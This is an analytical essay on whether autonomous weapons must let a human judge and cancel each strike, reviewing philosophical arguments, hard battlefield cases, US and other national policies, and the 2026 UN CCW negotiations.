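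For the third premise, Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence, lists what robots lack in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). Their sensors can't reliably separate civilians from soldiers, or recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they could code, since the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also have no common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. Sharkey gives the example of the Harpy, which dives on any radar that its database doesn't list as friendly. It can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

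Heyns (2017) states the fourth premise, that once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, its onboard computers determine whom to attack and when. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots adds in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) that at activation nobody knows exactly what the weapon will strike, or where and when.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who founded a committee for robot arms control with Sharkey and two others, draws the broadest conclusion. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgement before each use of lethal force.

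### Following a rule and judging a case

A program applies a rule by checking conditions that somebody has specified, such as a score above 0.8 and a position inside a box on the map. Suchman argues that rules for soldiers work differently. "Do not attack civilians" leaves out nearly everything a soldier needs to know to obey it. The rule still works because the people who wrote it expect soldiers to interpret it on the spot.

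Asaro illustrates how much interpretation this can take. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, the act must be likely to cause military harm or to harm people or property that the law protects, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

A man digging beside a road meets all three conditions if he is burying a bomb to attack an enemy patrol, and none if he is clearing a drain. If he is burying the bomb to kill a neighbour in a family feud, he fails the third, because violence between civilians is not part of the war. A camera overhead might record the same spade and hole in all three cases.

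Suchman also uses a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a missile shield. Engineers can use simulation to check whether software executes its specification correctly, but not whether the specification suits the situation in which somebody uses the software. The drone that attacks the family's old army lorry executes its specification correctly, but the specification doesn't suit the situation.

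In this argument, judgement means noticing that a case differs from those the rule was written for, deciding whether the difference matters, and acting on that decision. Sharkey distinguishes this from calculation by dividing the proportionality problem into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon so that fewer civilians die, and the US military already has software for that. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, such software might find a bomb that would kill only 50 of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

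### A stick, a dropped rifle and a funeral

A drone that looks for armed men might attack a child carrying a stick on his shoulder like a rifle. This would mostly be a failure of perception, which a sharper camera or more training pictures of children with sticks could correct.

The case becomes harder if the boy is carrying a real rifle to protect his goats. A better detector would make the attack more likely, since it would confirm the weapon. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm isn't enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Someone has to work out what the boy is doing with the rifle.

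Judgement can also stop an attack that the rules might allow. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* retells a story from Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan, in which a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her. An attack on her by an autonomous weapon might have been legal, and a weapon programmed to attack enemy spotters would have needed a separate instruction to spare children.

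In the second case, a fighter drops his weapon while a drone is diving towards him. Under Additional Protocol I he is protected once he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he neither fights on nor tries to escape. He is also protected if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself. But he may have dropped his rifle because it jammed, and be running to fetch another. A rule against attacking anyone unarmed would protect him even then, which few armies would accept. Requiring raised hands as the sign of surrender would leave out a man who cannot raise his because his arm is broken.

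Surrender is the case that best supports the critics. A man may surrender after launch, his surrender takes effect at once, and it depends partly on what he intends. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the intentions behind their actions, which a robot could not do. That argument is slightly overstated for surrender, because the Protocol protects a man who "clearly" expresses his intention, and he does so with visible signs that software can learn to recognise. But the software could miss an improvised surrender, such as a man waving his shirt or lying face down, if its programmers had prepared only for raised hands.

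Suppose 40 men gather at the edge of a field. Several have rifles, vehicles keep arriving, and six of the men are carrying a long box. They could be fighters preparing to move ammunition or villagers burying someone. A drone might detect clues such as the slow pace or the graves nearby, but not a report that a local man died yesterday. A supervisor can ask about that report, while a drone without a communications link can use only what its sensors detect.

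But a person can fail this test as badly as a machine. The camera operator in Uruzgan saw travellers praying and took it as proof that they were Taliban, and someone with the same expectations might well mistake the funeral for a muster. A simple rule against attacking groups of more than a dozen people would have saved the mourners without any need to recognise a funeral, although it would also have spared a real muster. Even after recognising the funeral, somebody might have to weigh killing any fighters among the mourners against the deaths of everyone else at the graveside.

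### Planners act on what they expect

The usual objection to the first premise is that nobody knows when they fire what the facts will be at impact, so commanders have to act on what they expect. According to *Normative Epistemology*, if a child walks into a targeted building after launch, people have generally treated the death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew.

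This is right about blame, but the critics can reply that blame is separate from whether the strike should continue. If the crew learn of the child while they can still turn the missile away, their earlier good faith doesn't entitle them to carry on. The duty to cancel an attack exists for this reason. The first premise should therefore refer to the facts up to the last moment when someone could stop the strike.

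The corrected premise is hard to deny, but it proves less. Once an artillery shell is in the air, no later fact can change what the gunners ought to do. The premise shows only that being able to stop a strike is valuable. Whether an army must preserve that ability depends on what it would have to give up to do so and how likely anyone is to need it.

### Places where little changes

Civilians are unlikely to come near a warship on the open sea, far from any shipping lane, or a radar in an empty desert. Heyns and Suchman both make allowances for cases like these. Heyns accepted in his UN report that an autonomous weapon might meet legal standards if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. Suchman leaves aside defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an uncrewed device.

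Wood (2025) builds a wider case on such differences in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He accepts that the principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but denies that it can justify a blanket ban on those that exist now or soon will. He thinks critics define these weapons too broadly and hold them to a standard that the law doesn't set. Similarly, a rifle is lawful under the ordinary law of weapons even though a soldier can use it unlawfully.

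Even if the second premise is true everywhere, it may matter far more in some places than in others. Suppose a programmer's list covers 95 per cent of the changes that could make a strike wrong. If such a change happens in one strike in ten in a town, the list will fail in one strike in 200. If it happens in one strike in 1,000 at sea, the list will fail in one in 20,000.

One reply is that an attack can itself change the facts. If the first drone sets the warship on fire, the crew may take to the lifeboats, and the law protects shipwrecked sailors who have stopped fighting. A second drone arriving a minute later would find a hull that still matches its target profile, with survivors in the water around it. A programmer could foresee that case and set later drones not to attack burning ships.

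Suchman replies more generally that she thinks the boundaries of combat zones are becoming more fluid. She is answering opponents of a ban, who sometimes imagine zones where any human being is a legitimate target. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, so near the front, supports her view, and the family behind the barn shows that an empty place may not stay empty. So the second premise gives good reason to keep drones that search for targets away from towns and roads, but much less reason to keep them off the open sea.

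### Soldiers who are never frightened

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, rejects the third premise. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that it may eventually be possible to build autonomous weapons that cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do. He therefore considers a ban premature, though he wants armies to introduce the weapons carefully, gradually and with restrictions.

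According to Sharkey, a US Surgeon General's report on the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq disturbed Arkin. Frightened and angry soldiers shoot people they shouldn't, and a machine feels neither fear nor anger. It can also take risks that nobody would ask of a soldier. In Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council, a soldier facing an unknown person may shoot at once to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the person attacked it. Heyns also grants that robots would not act out of revenge or prejudice, or torture anyone unless somebody had programmed them to.

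Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a robot's attacks lawful. This part of the software checks each intended attack against coded rules and blocks those that break them. He also added a function called "guilt", which raises a number whenever the system, relying on human input, registers a violation. When the number passes a set limit, the robot can no longer fire.

Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and objects to calling it guilt. His more important criticism is that the governor can't observe the world itself and relies on other systems, which nobody had built in 2012, to identify whether the figure ahead is a wounded soldier or a baby. If those systems misidentify the goat-herding boy as a fighter, the governor will apply the law correctly, but to the wrong facts.

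Asaro instead answers that drone pilots already sit far from danger, so an army can spare them the fear without automating the decision. And if a machine did turn out to be better at recognising civilians, the army could have it advise a person, who would still make the decision.

Both suggestions have weaknesses. The crews in the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes were in no danger from the people they were watching, but still misread them because of what they expected to see. Advice also helps only if people weigh it sensibly, and the students in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment gave their own judgement too much weight. An adviser also cannot help a pilot whose link has failed, which is when armies most want the machine to act alone. When the link works and there is time, however, Asaro's arrangement keeps most of the benefit that Arkin promises.

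Arkin's comparison also depends on which people and machines he compares. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that claims about more humane autonomous weapons too often rest on an abstract and idealised picture, and that such weapons would weaken moral restraint by making killing more routine. In Kherson, where Russian pilots were deliberately attacking civilians, a programmable drone would not necessarily have helped the victims, because the pilots' commanders could have programmed it to attack civilians too.

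Heyns argues that a machine designed to do no worse than the law's minimum can't do better than it, whereas soldiers sometimes show mercy that nobody could have demanded of them. Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army raised the same concern after the Zaporizhzhia strike, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur. A pilot can hesitate, even at a great distance, and change their mind at the last moment, and Reisner doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. The case of Scharre's team and the girl with the goats is an example of the restraint that would be lost. Nobody knows how common such restraint is, though, because it leaves so little evidence.

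Arkin has shown that the third premise is too strong as a general claim. A machine that breaks off an attack whenever it detects a person doesn't need to understand the person, and it may save more lives than a distracted supervisor. The premise holds up better for surrender or the funeral, where the main difficulty is deciding what the scene means.

### Judgement before launch

The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher hold that judgement exercised before launch can be enough. In their view, people exercise that judgement when they choose the weapon, the place, the time and how much civilian harm to risk, and the program then carries out their decision. If they are right, a pre-programmed engagement still involves plenty of human judgement.

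The fourth premise therefore needs correcting. A pre-programmed engagement rules out judgement only after launch, and only if nobody is watching with a working veto. A supervisor who can cancel the attack can still exercise judgement during it, even though the target profile was fixed hours before.

The critics' best answer is that judging a kind of target differs from judging a particular one. An officer who releases a drone to look for any army truck has approved only a description, unlike the officer who approved eight particular trucks at dawn. The officer who approves a description therefore misses anything special about the truck the drone finds, even if it was already true before launch.

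Judgement before launch also has to be the commander's own. Jovana Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) examines software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which could combine information from many sensors and manage parts of a battle. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent could choose which sensors to use, decide which readings to trust and return an answer with reasons. In doing so, it would also decide what counts as evidence, and Davidovic argues that approving the answer no longer gives the commander effective control.

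She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. But her argument exposes a weakness in the defence of early judgement. The officer who declared the farm empty at noon had pictures from a reconnaissance drone. If the officer had seen only the words "no civilians" in a software summary, the strike would have depended on a judgement that perhaps no person had made.

### Whether machines can judge and whether they should

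Asaro divides the debate into an empirical question, whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well, and a moral one, whether it should make them at all. Opponents of autonomous weapons often answer no to both questions together, but the two answers have different grounds.

| | "Machines can't judge well enough" | "A person ought to decide in any case" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the claim protects | Mainly civilians, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering | Everyone, including enemy soldiers in combat |
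| Whether it depends on facts changing after launch | Largely | No |
| What could overturn it | Evidence that machines attack fewer people wrongly | A moral or legal argument, but no record of performance |
| What should happen if machines improve | Armies could use them more widely | The restriction stays |

Suchman makes only the empirical claim in her briefing, explicitly basing her case on evidence rather than principle. Sharkey admits in a footnote that some unforeseen development could change his mind, but he thinks nobody should rely on that where lives are at stake. In 2012 he thought that limited visual discrimination might be possible in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but drones in Ukraine were picking out vehicles from a kilometre away less than fifteen years later. He was more doubtful that machines would ever match human common sense on the battlefield, and their ability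 to recognise vehicles doesn't refute that.

Davidovic's agents challenge Suchman's case more strongly. Suchman contrasted people, who interpret rules, with machines, which need someone to specify every condition unambiguously. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language fits that description of machines less well. If a drone's camera shows four vehicles and an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number, Davidovic thinks such an agent could treat the mismatch as important. That is at least close to noticing something that no programmer listed. The example doesn't show that the agent would reliably notice the right things, or that the small computer in an attack drone could run it. But anyone who says that machines can't judge now has to keep checking whether that is still true.

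The claim of principle does not depend on test results. Asaro would reject automated decisions to kill however well the machine performed, because he thinks a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered it. He compares it with a trial, where the accused has a right to have somebody ask whether the rule fits the case. Human Rights Watch argues that machines can't understand or respect the value of a human life. Heyns held that somebody has to take responsibility for each death. When he presented his report, he said, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," as quoted in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

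The principle could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose supervised drones wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes, and autonomous ones kill three. Anyone who insists on supervision then has to accept seven more deaths per 1,000 strikes. Heyns points out, however, that weapons which reduce the deaths in each conflict could still increase the total if they make force easier to use. If an army carried out 4,000 strikes with autonomous drones because they were cheap and safe for its own side, they would kill 12 civilians, compared with ten in 1,000 supervised strikes. But that reply is about consequences, so better evidence could overturn it too.

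Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors whom Asaro quotes, say that the argument stops at a moral principle that "one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which assumes human agents throughout. His answer is only partly convincing, because the Geneva Conventions were written when all soldiers were human, and assuming human soldiers does not by itself prohibit machines from taking their place. Many objections of principle appeal instead to human dignity, but Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that this appeal has also been criticised.

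The principle would rule out some strikes that have a human in the loop. Asaro requires the person deciding to have enough time, training and information, and to be accountable for the decision. He says someone who presses a button for each name on a list may be no better than an automaton. If officers in Gaza really did approve targets after 20 seconds, those approvals would probably not meet his requirements.

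What the principle requires at the farm is less clear. Asaro wants an informed human decision "regarding those lives" in every use of force. A pilot who marks the army truck has made such a decision about its driver. If the link then fails and a child walks up, nobody has made a decision about the child. On a strict reading, if a bystander might appear, the principle forbids any weapon that nobody can recall, which would include most artillery. On a looser reading, the decision about the truck is enough, and the principle doesn't protect the child. The case for keeping someone able to stop the drone then depends on how likely a child is to appear, and on whether a person or a program would be better at noticing the child and turning the drone away in time.

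## What governments require of the human supervisor

No major military power appears to have adopted a binding rule that clearly requires its forces to keep someone able to stop a drone strike if, for example, a child approaches the target. Official policies call for human judgement, involvement or control, but mostly do not specify how late in a strike a person must still be able to exercise it. The law already obliges people to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether it also obliges armed forces to make cancelling possible, and a national policy or a treaty could settle that.

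### What the American directive requires

The main U.S. policy is still the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or say when they must exercise that judgement, so a commander can do so before launch.

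Some of the directive's more detailed clauses come closer to requiring a way to stop an attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, an officer who sends a drone to attack a truck could require that nobody be within 50 metres of the truck. If a child came that close and the drone's sensors could detect the child, the drone would have to break off or get further input from an operator. But the directive doesn't oblige the officer to set such a condition.

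The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI. Under one of them, AI should be designed with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone that dives on the truck it was sent to destroy is behaving as intended, even if a child is beside the truck. Under the same principle, AI should also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the child's death would surely be one. Read strictly, that would give the critics much of what they want. But it is a general aim for designers, and the directive sets no test of whether a particular drone can detect and avoid such consequences in the last seconds of a strike.

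Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an operator can step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" only if the weapon is operator-supervised, and the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Two analysts writing for the Lieber Institute conclude that the directive requires commanders and operators to be able to override a system when necessary. That is a generous interpretation, because the directive's general rules require only clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

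The directive has stricter rules for approving new weapons. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

Under these rules, a drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if a pilot marks a truck two kilometres away and the link ends at lock-on. A drone that finds its own truck does need review, even if a supervisor watches the whole flight and can stop it until just before impact. One reason for the difference is that the first drone is much less likely to attack the wrong vehicle. But if a child approaches the truck after lock-on, only the supervised drone can still be turned away.

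The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the general requirement for human judgement.

### The revision that was due in September

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to a new chapter on the future, systems in which a human initiates actions will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

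"Monitoring" is as ambiguous here as it was for Germany's Mantis system, since it may or may not include a veto.

The chapter is a forecast and doesn't order anyone to field such weapons. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for effects and timing. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't include any.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set the Pentagon a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

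By early December, three months after the deadline, no revised directive appeared to be public. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

In one promising definition, the memorandum requires AI for national security to be controllable, which means that people can follow how a system operates and what results, and "take corrective action as needed". If the new directive applied this to each strike, it would come close to requiring a working veto. If it applied this only to a weapons programme, the corrective action could be a software update after the child was dead. The memorandum's criticism of the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations suggests that the White House is more interested in speed than in new restrictions.

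Outside advice about the revision has focused on definitions. Tan argued in July that they needed an update rather than an overhaul. CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Software that recommends targets could then fall under the same rules as the drone. This would matter when a person approves a strike based on a label, but it would not give anyone more time to stop the drone.

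The AI company Anthropic, whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute. The June memorandum seeks to prevent companies from disabling an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially changing it without the government's approval. Any requirement for a human supervisor would therefore have to come from law or the Pentagon's own policy.

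It is uncertain how closely the Pentagon follows its own policy. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered a small sample of the department's more than 300 projects, including some at an early stage and some that were not weapons.

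The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. The memo's mission statement, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and on a large scale, and doesn't mention supervision.

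### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, used it in a parliamentary answer after the November conference in Geneva. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* summarises his answer. He said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement.

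"Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control". A pilot who can turn a drone away is involved in the strike, but so is an officer who marked out an area on a map an hour earlier. It is unclear from Pollard's answer, as summarised, which kind of involvement is required.

The choice matters because British policy may be changing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that defence officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official said, "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Pollard's formula would fit either outcome, since a person can be involved without choosing each target.

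Ukraine reportedly bans full autonomy in the final stage of a strike, but no published text seems to show what the ban covers. It might require a person to approve the target before the final dive, or to stay connected to the drone until impact. Official practice fits the first meaning much better. In the September trial, pilots took their hands off the controls for the last stretch, and the ministry's assurance that a human decides whether to strike applies only to the start of an attack.

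In the air, the Octopus interceptor needs even less human approval. Semafor reports that, on the ground, AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. A ban that applied only while the control link worked would not cover most of the cases in which the army wants autonomy.

Russia holds that existing law is enough and opposes a new treaty. If the investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike are right, a Russian unit launched drones without antennas at a city. In that case, Russia either had no rule requiring that someone be able to stop a strike, or had one that did not bind that unit.

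China has addressed the question more directly than the others. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described acceptable ones as weapons that people can suspend at any time. The ban may be narrower than the rule critics want, because China listed several characteristics of unacceptable weapons besides the impossibility of stopping them, including indiscriminate killing and the ability to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these characteristics, the ban would not cover a drone that nobody can recall but whose software never changes. Because the paper was a diplomatic proposal, it also offers little information about what Chinese drone crews must do.

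### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The Red Cross has the clearest wording on late intervention. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". Unlike "appropriate", "timely" rules out a veto that arrives after impact, however lawful the original decision was. The Red Cross would still make an exception for some weapons that can destroy or neutralise themselves.

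In a working paper for the last session of the expert talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military because of what they are, such as tanks and military radars, so an autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed.

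Rules of this kind settle some of a supervisor's decisions in advance. They would have forbidden the "Terminator mode" drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar, and an autonomous attack on an ordinary petrol station. They would also remove many of the hardest judgements, such as whether a man who has dropped his rifle is surrendering. They would do little to protect the family in the old army lorry, because the lorry looks exactly like an object that is military by nature. They would also do little to protect a child standing beside a real army truck.

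Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. Before the November conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in demanding a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Their joint statement calls for prohibitions and controls but doesn't specify how late in an attack a person must be able to intervene. "Meaningful" would need a definition as much as "appropriate" does, since even a C-RAM operator with half a second to object has some control.

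The table applies these rules and proposals to three drones attacking the army truck at the farm.

| | Pilot marks the truck; link ends at lock-on | Drone finds the truck; supervisor has a veto | Drone finds the truck; no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | Senior review | Senior review |
| ICRC proposals | Probably not covered | Allowed, with limits on use and timely intervention | Allowed only under the exception for weapons that can neutralise themselves |
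| Campaigners' proposals | Probably not covered | Allowed if the control is meaningful | Probably prohibited |

All three proposals are weakest in the first column. They cover autonomous weapons, and a drone whose pilot has marked a specific truck usually doesn't count as one. Yet nobody can turn that drone away from a child during the last 500 metres, or the last two kilometres with newer software. A treaty could strictly regulate drones that choose their own targets and still leave the most common form of AI guidance in Ukraine almost untouched.

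### The text of 4 September

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members gave a group of government experts three years to draw up "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

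Much of the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft from the experts' negotiations, restates existing law. It prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians and requires users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also bars states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, except the few they need for training or developing countermeasures.

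The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Whether this includes the power to stop a strike depends on the context and on what counts as control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether, in some situations, people could exercise judgement and control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they could, the officer who declared the farm empty at noon would satisfy the clause.

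Delegates also argued about where to put the phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that in early 2026 the chair moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move could imply that the clause requires more than existing law does. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith depends on the person's attitude, so an officer who sincerely believed the farm was empty could meet that standard even if nobody could recall the drone.

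The final report kept both "control" and "human judgment", but states disagree about what these words require. Türkiye stated for the record, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript, that they set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Someone could accept that reading and still argue for a veto, because the ability to cancel a strike is much less than constant direct control. The report does not explicitly favour either side, which may be why both could accept it.

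Campaign groups said negotiators had watered down the definition and the measures to protect civilians, according to *128 countries agree text on lethal autonomous weapons*, an article on the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily.

### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose new binding rules, including the United States and Russia, argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. American delegates add that no single threshold for human input can suit every weapon. A system defending a base against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. This is a good objection to a rule that somebody must approve every shot, but a weaker one to a rule about stopping attacks on ground targets, because that rule could exempt interceptors.

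Their other practical argument is that fixed rules would handicap armies whose opponents ignore them. This can happen. In the earlier jamming example, the army lost more than two thirds of its hits by breaking off attacks whenever the link failed. Few armies would accept that during an invasion unless the rule applied only where civilians were likely to be.

States that want new rules see gaps in accountability. In den Bosch summarised their view in a report by ThePrint, saying that the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. One such gap is that the passengers of the unforeseeable bus beside the fuel truck could die without anyone breaking a rule. If a treaty required a working means of cancellation, choosing a drone that nobody could call back would itself be a violation.

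Supporters of existing law can correctly reply that no one is criminally responsible for some deaths in war, and that artillery can kill the same passengers just as lawfully. But governments already disagree about whether the duty to cancel includes a duty to keep watch, so telling them to apply existing law doesn't settle what they must do. A new rule would be most useful on this point, even if it only made the stricter reading explicit.

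A treaty would be much less useful against an army that means to kill civilians. The attacks in Kherson were already crimes, and the pilots could see their victims. A treaty is most likely to change the behaviour of states that try to obey the law but would otherwise read it narrowly.

### Two more years of talks

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that the rest support.

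The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. They gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and that it could be a binding protocol. The campaigners counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, but the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

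Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. That doesn't commit it to a treaty, because the mandate also covers whether the law needs developing at all.

Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than a decade of discussion, the parties have agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, but the experts won't say whether it should be binding for at least two more years, and armies will keep buying drones in the meantime.

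Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote the objectors, and write a much clearer rule on timely intervention. But the states with the most armed drones might stay away, as the nuclear powers have from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A text that everyone accepts in Geneva may cover those states but leave the supervisor's powers vague.

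In either forum, negotiators would have to decide how close to impact a person must still be able to cancel the strike, what a drone must do when its link fails, and whether the rule covers a drone whose pilot has already marked the target. The terms "appropriate", "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" leave all three questions open. Unless negotiators settle the last one, an army could comply fully even if nobody could turn the drone away from the child.
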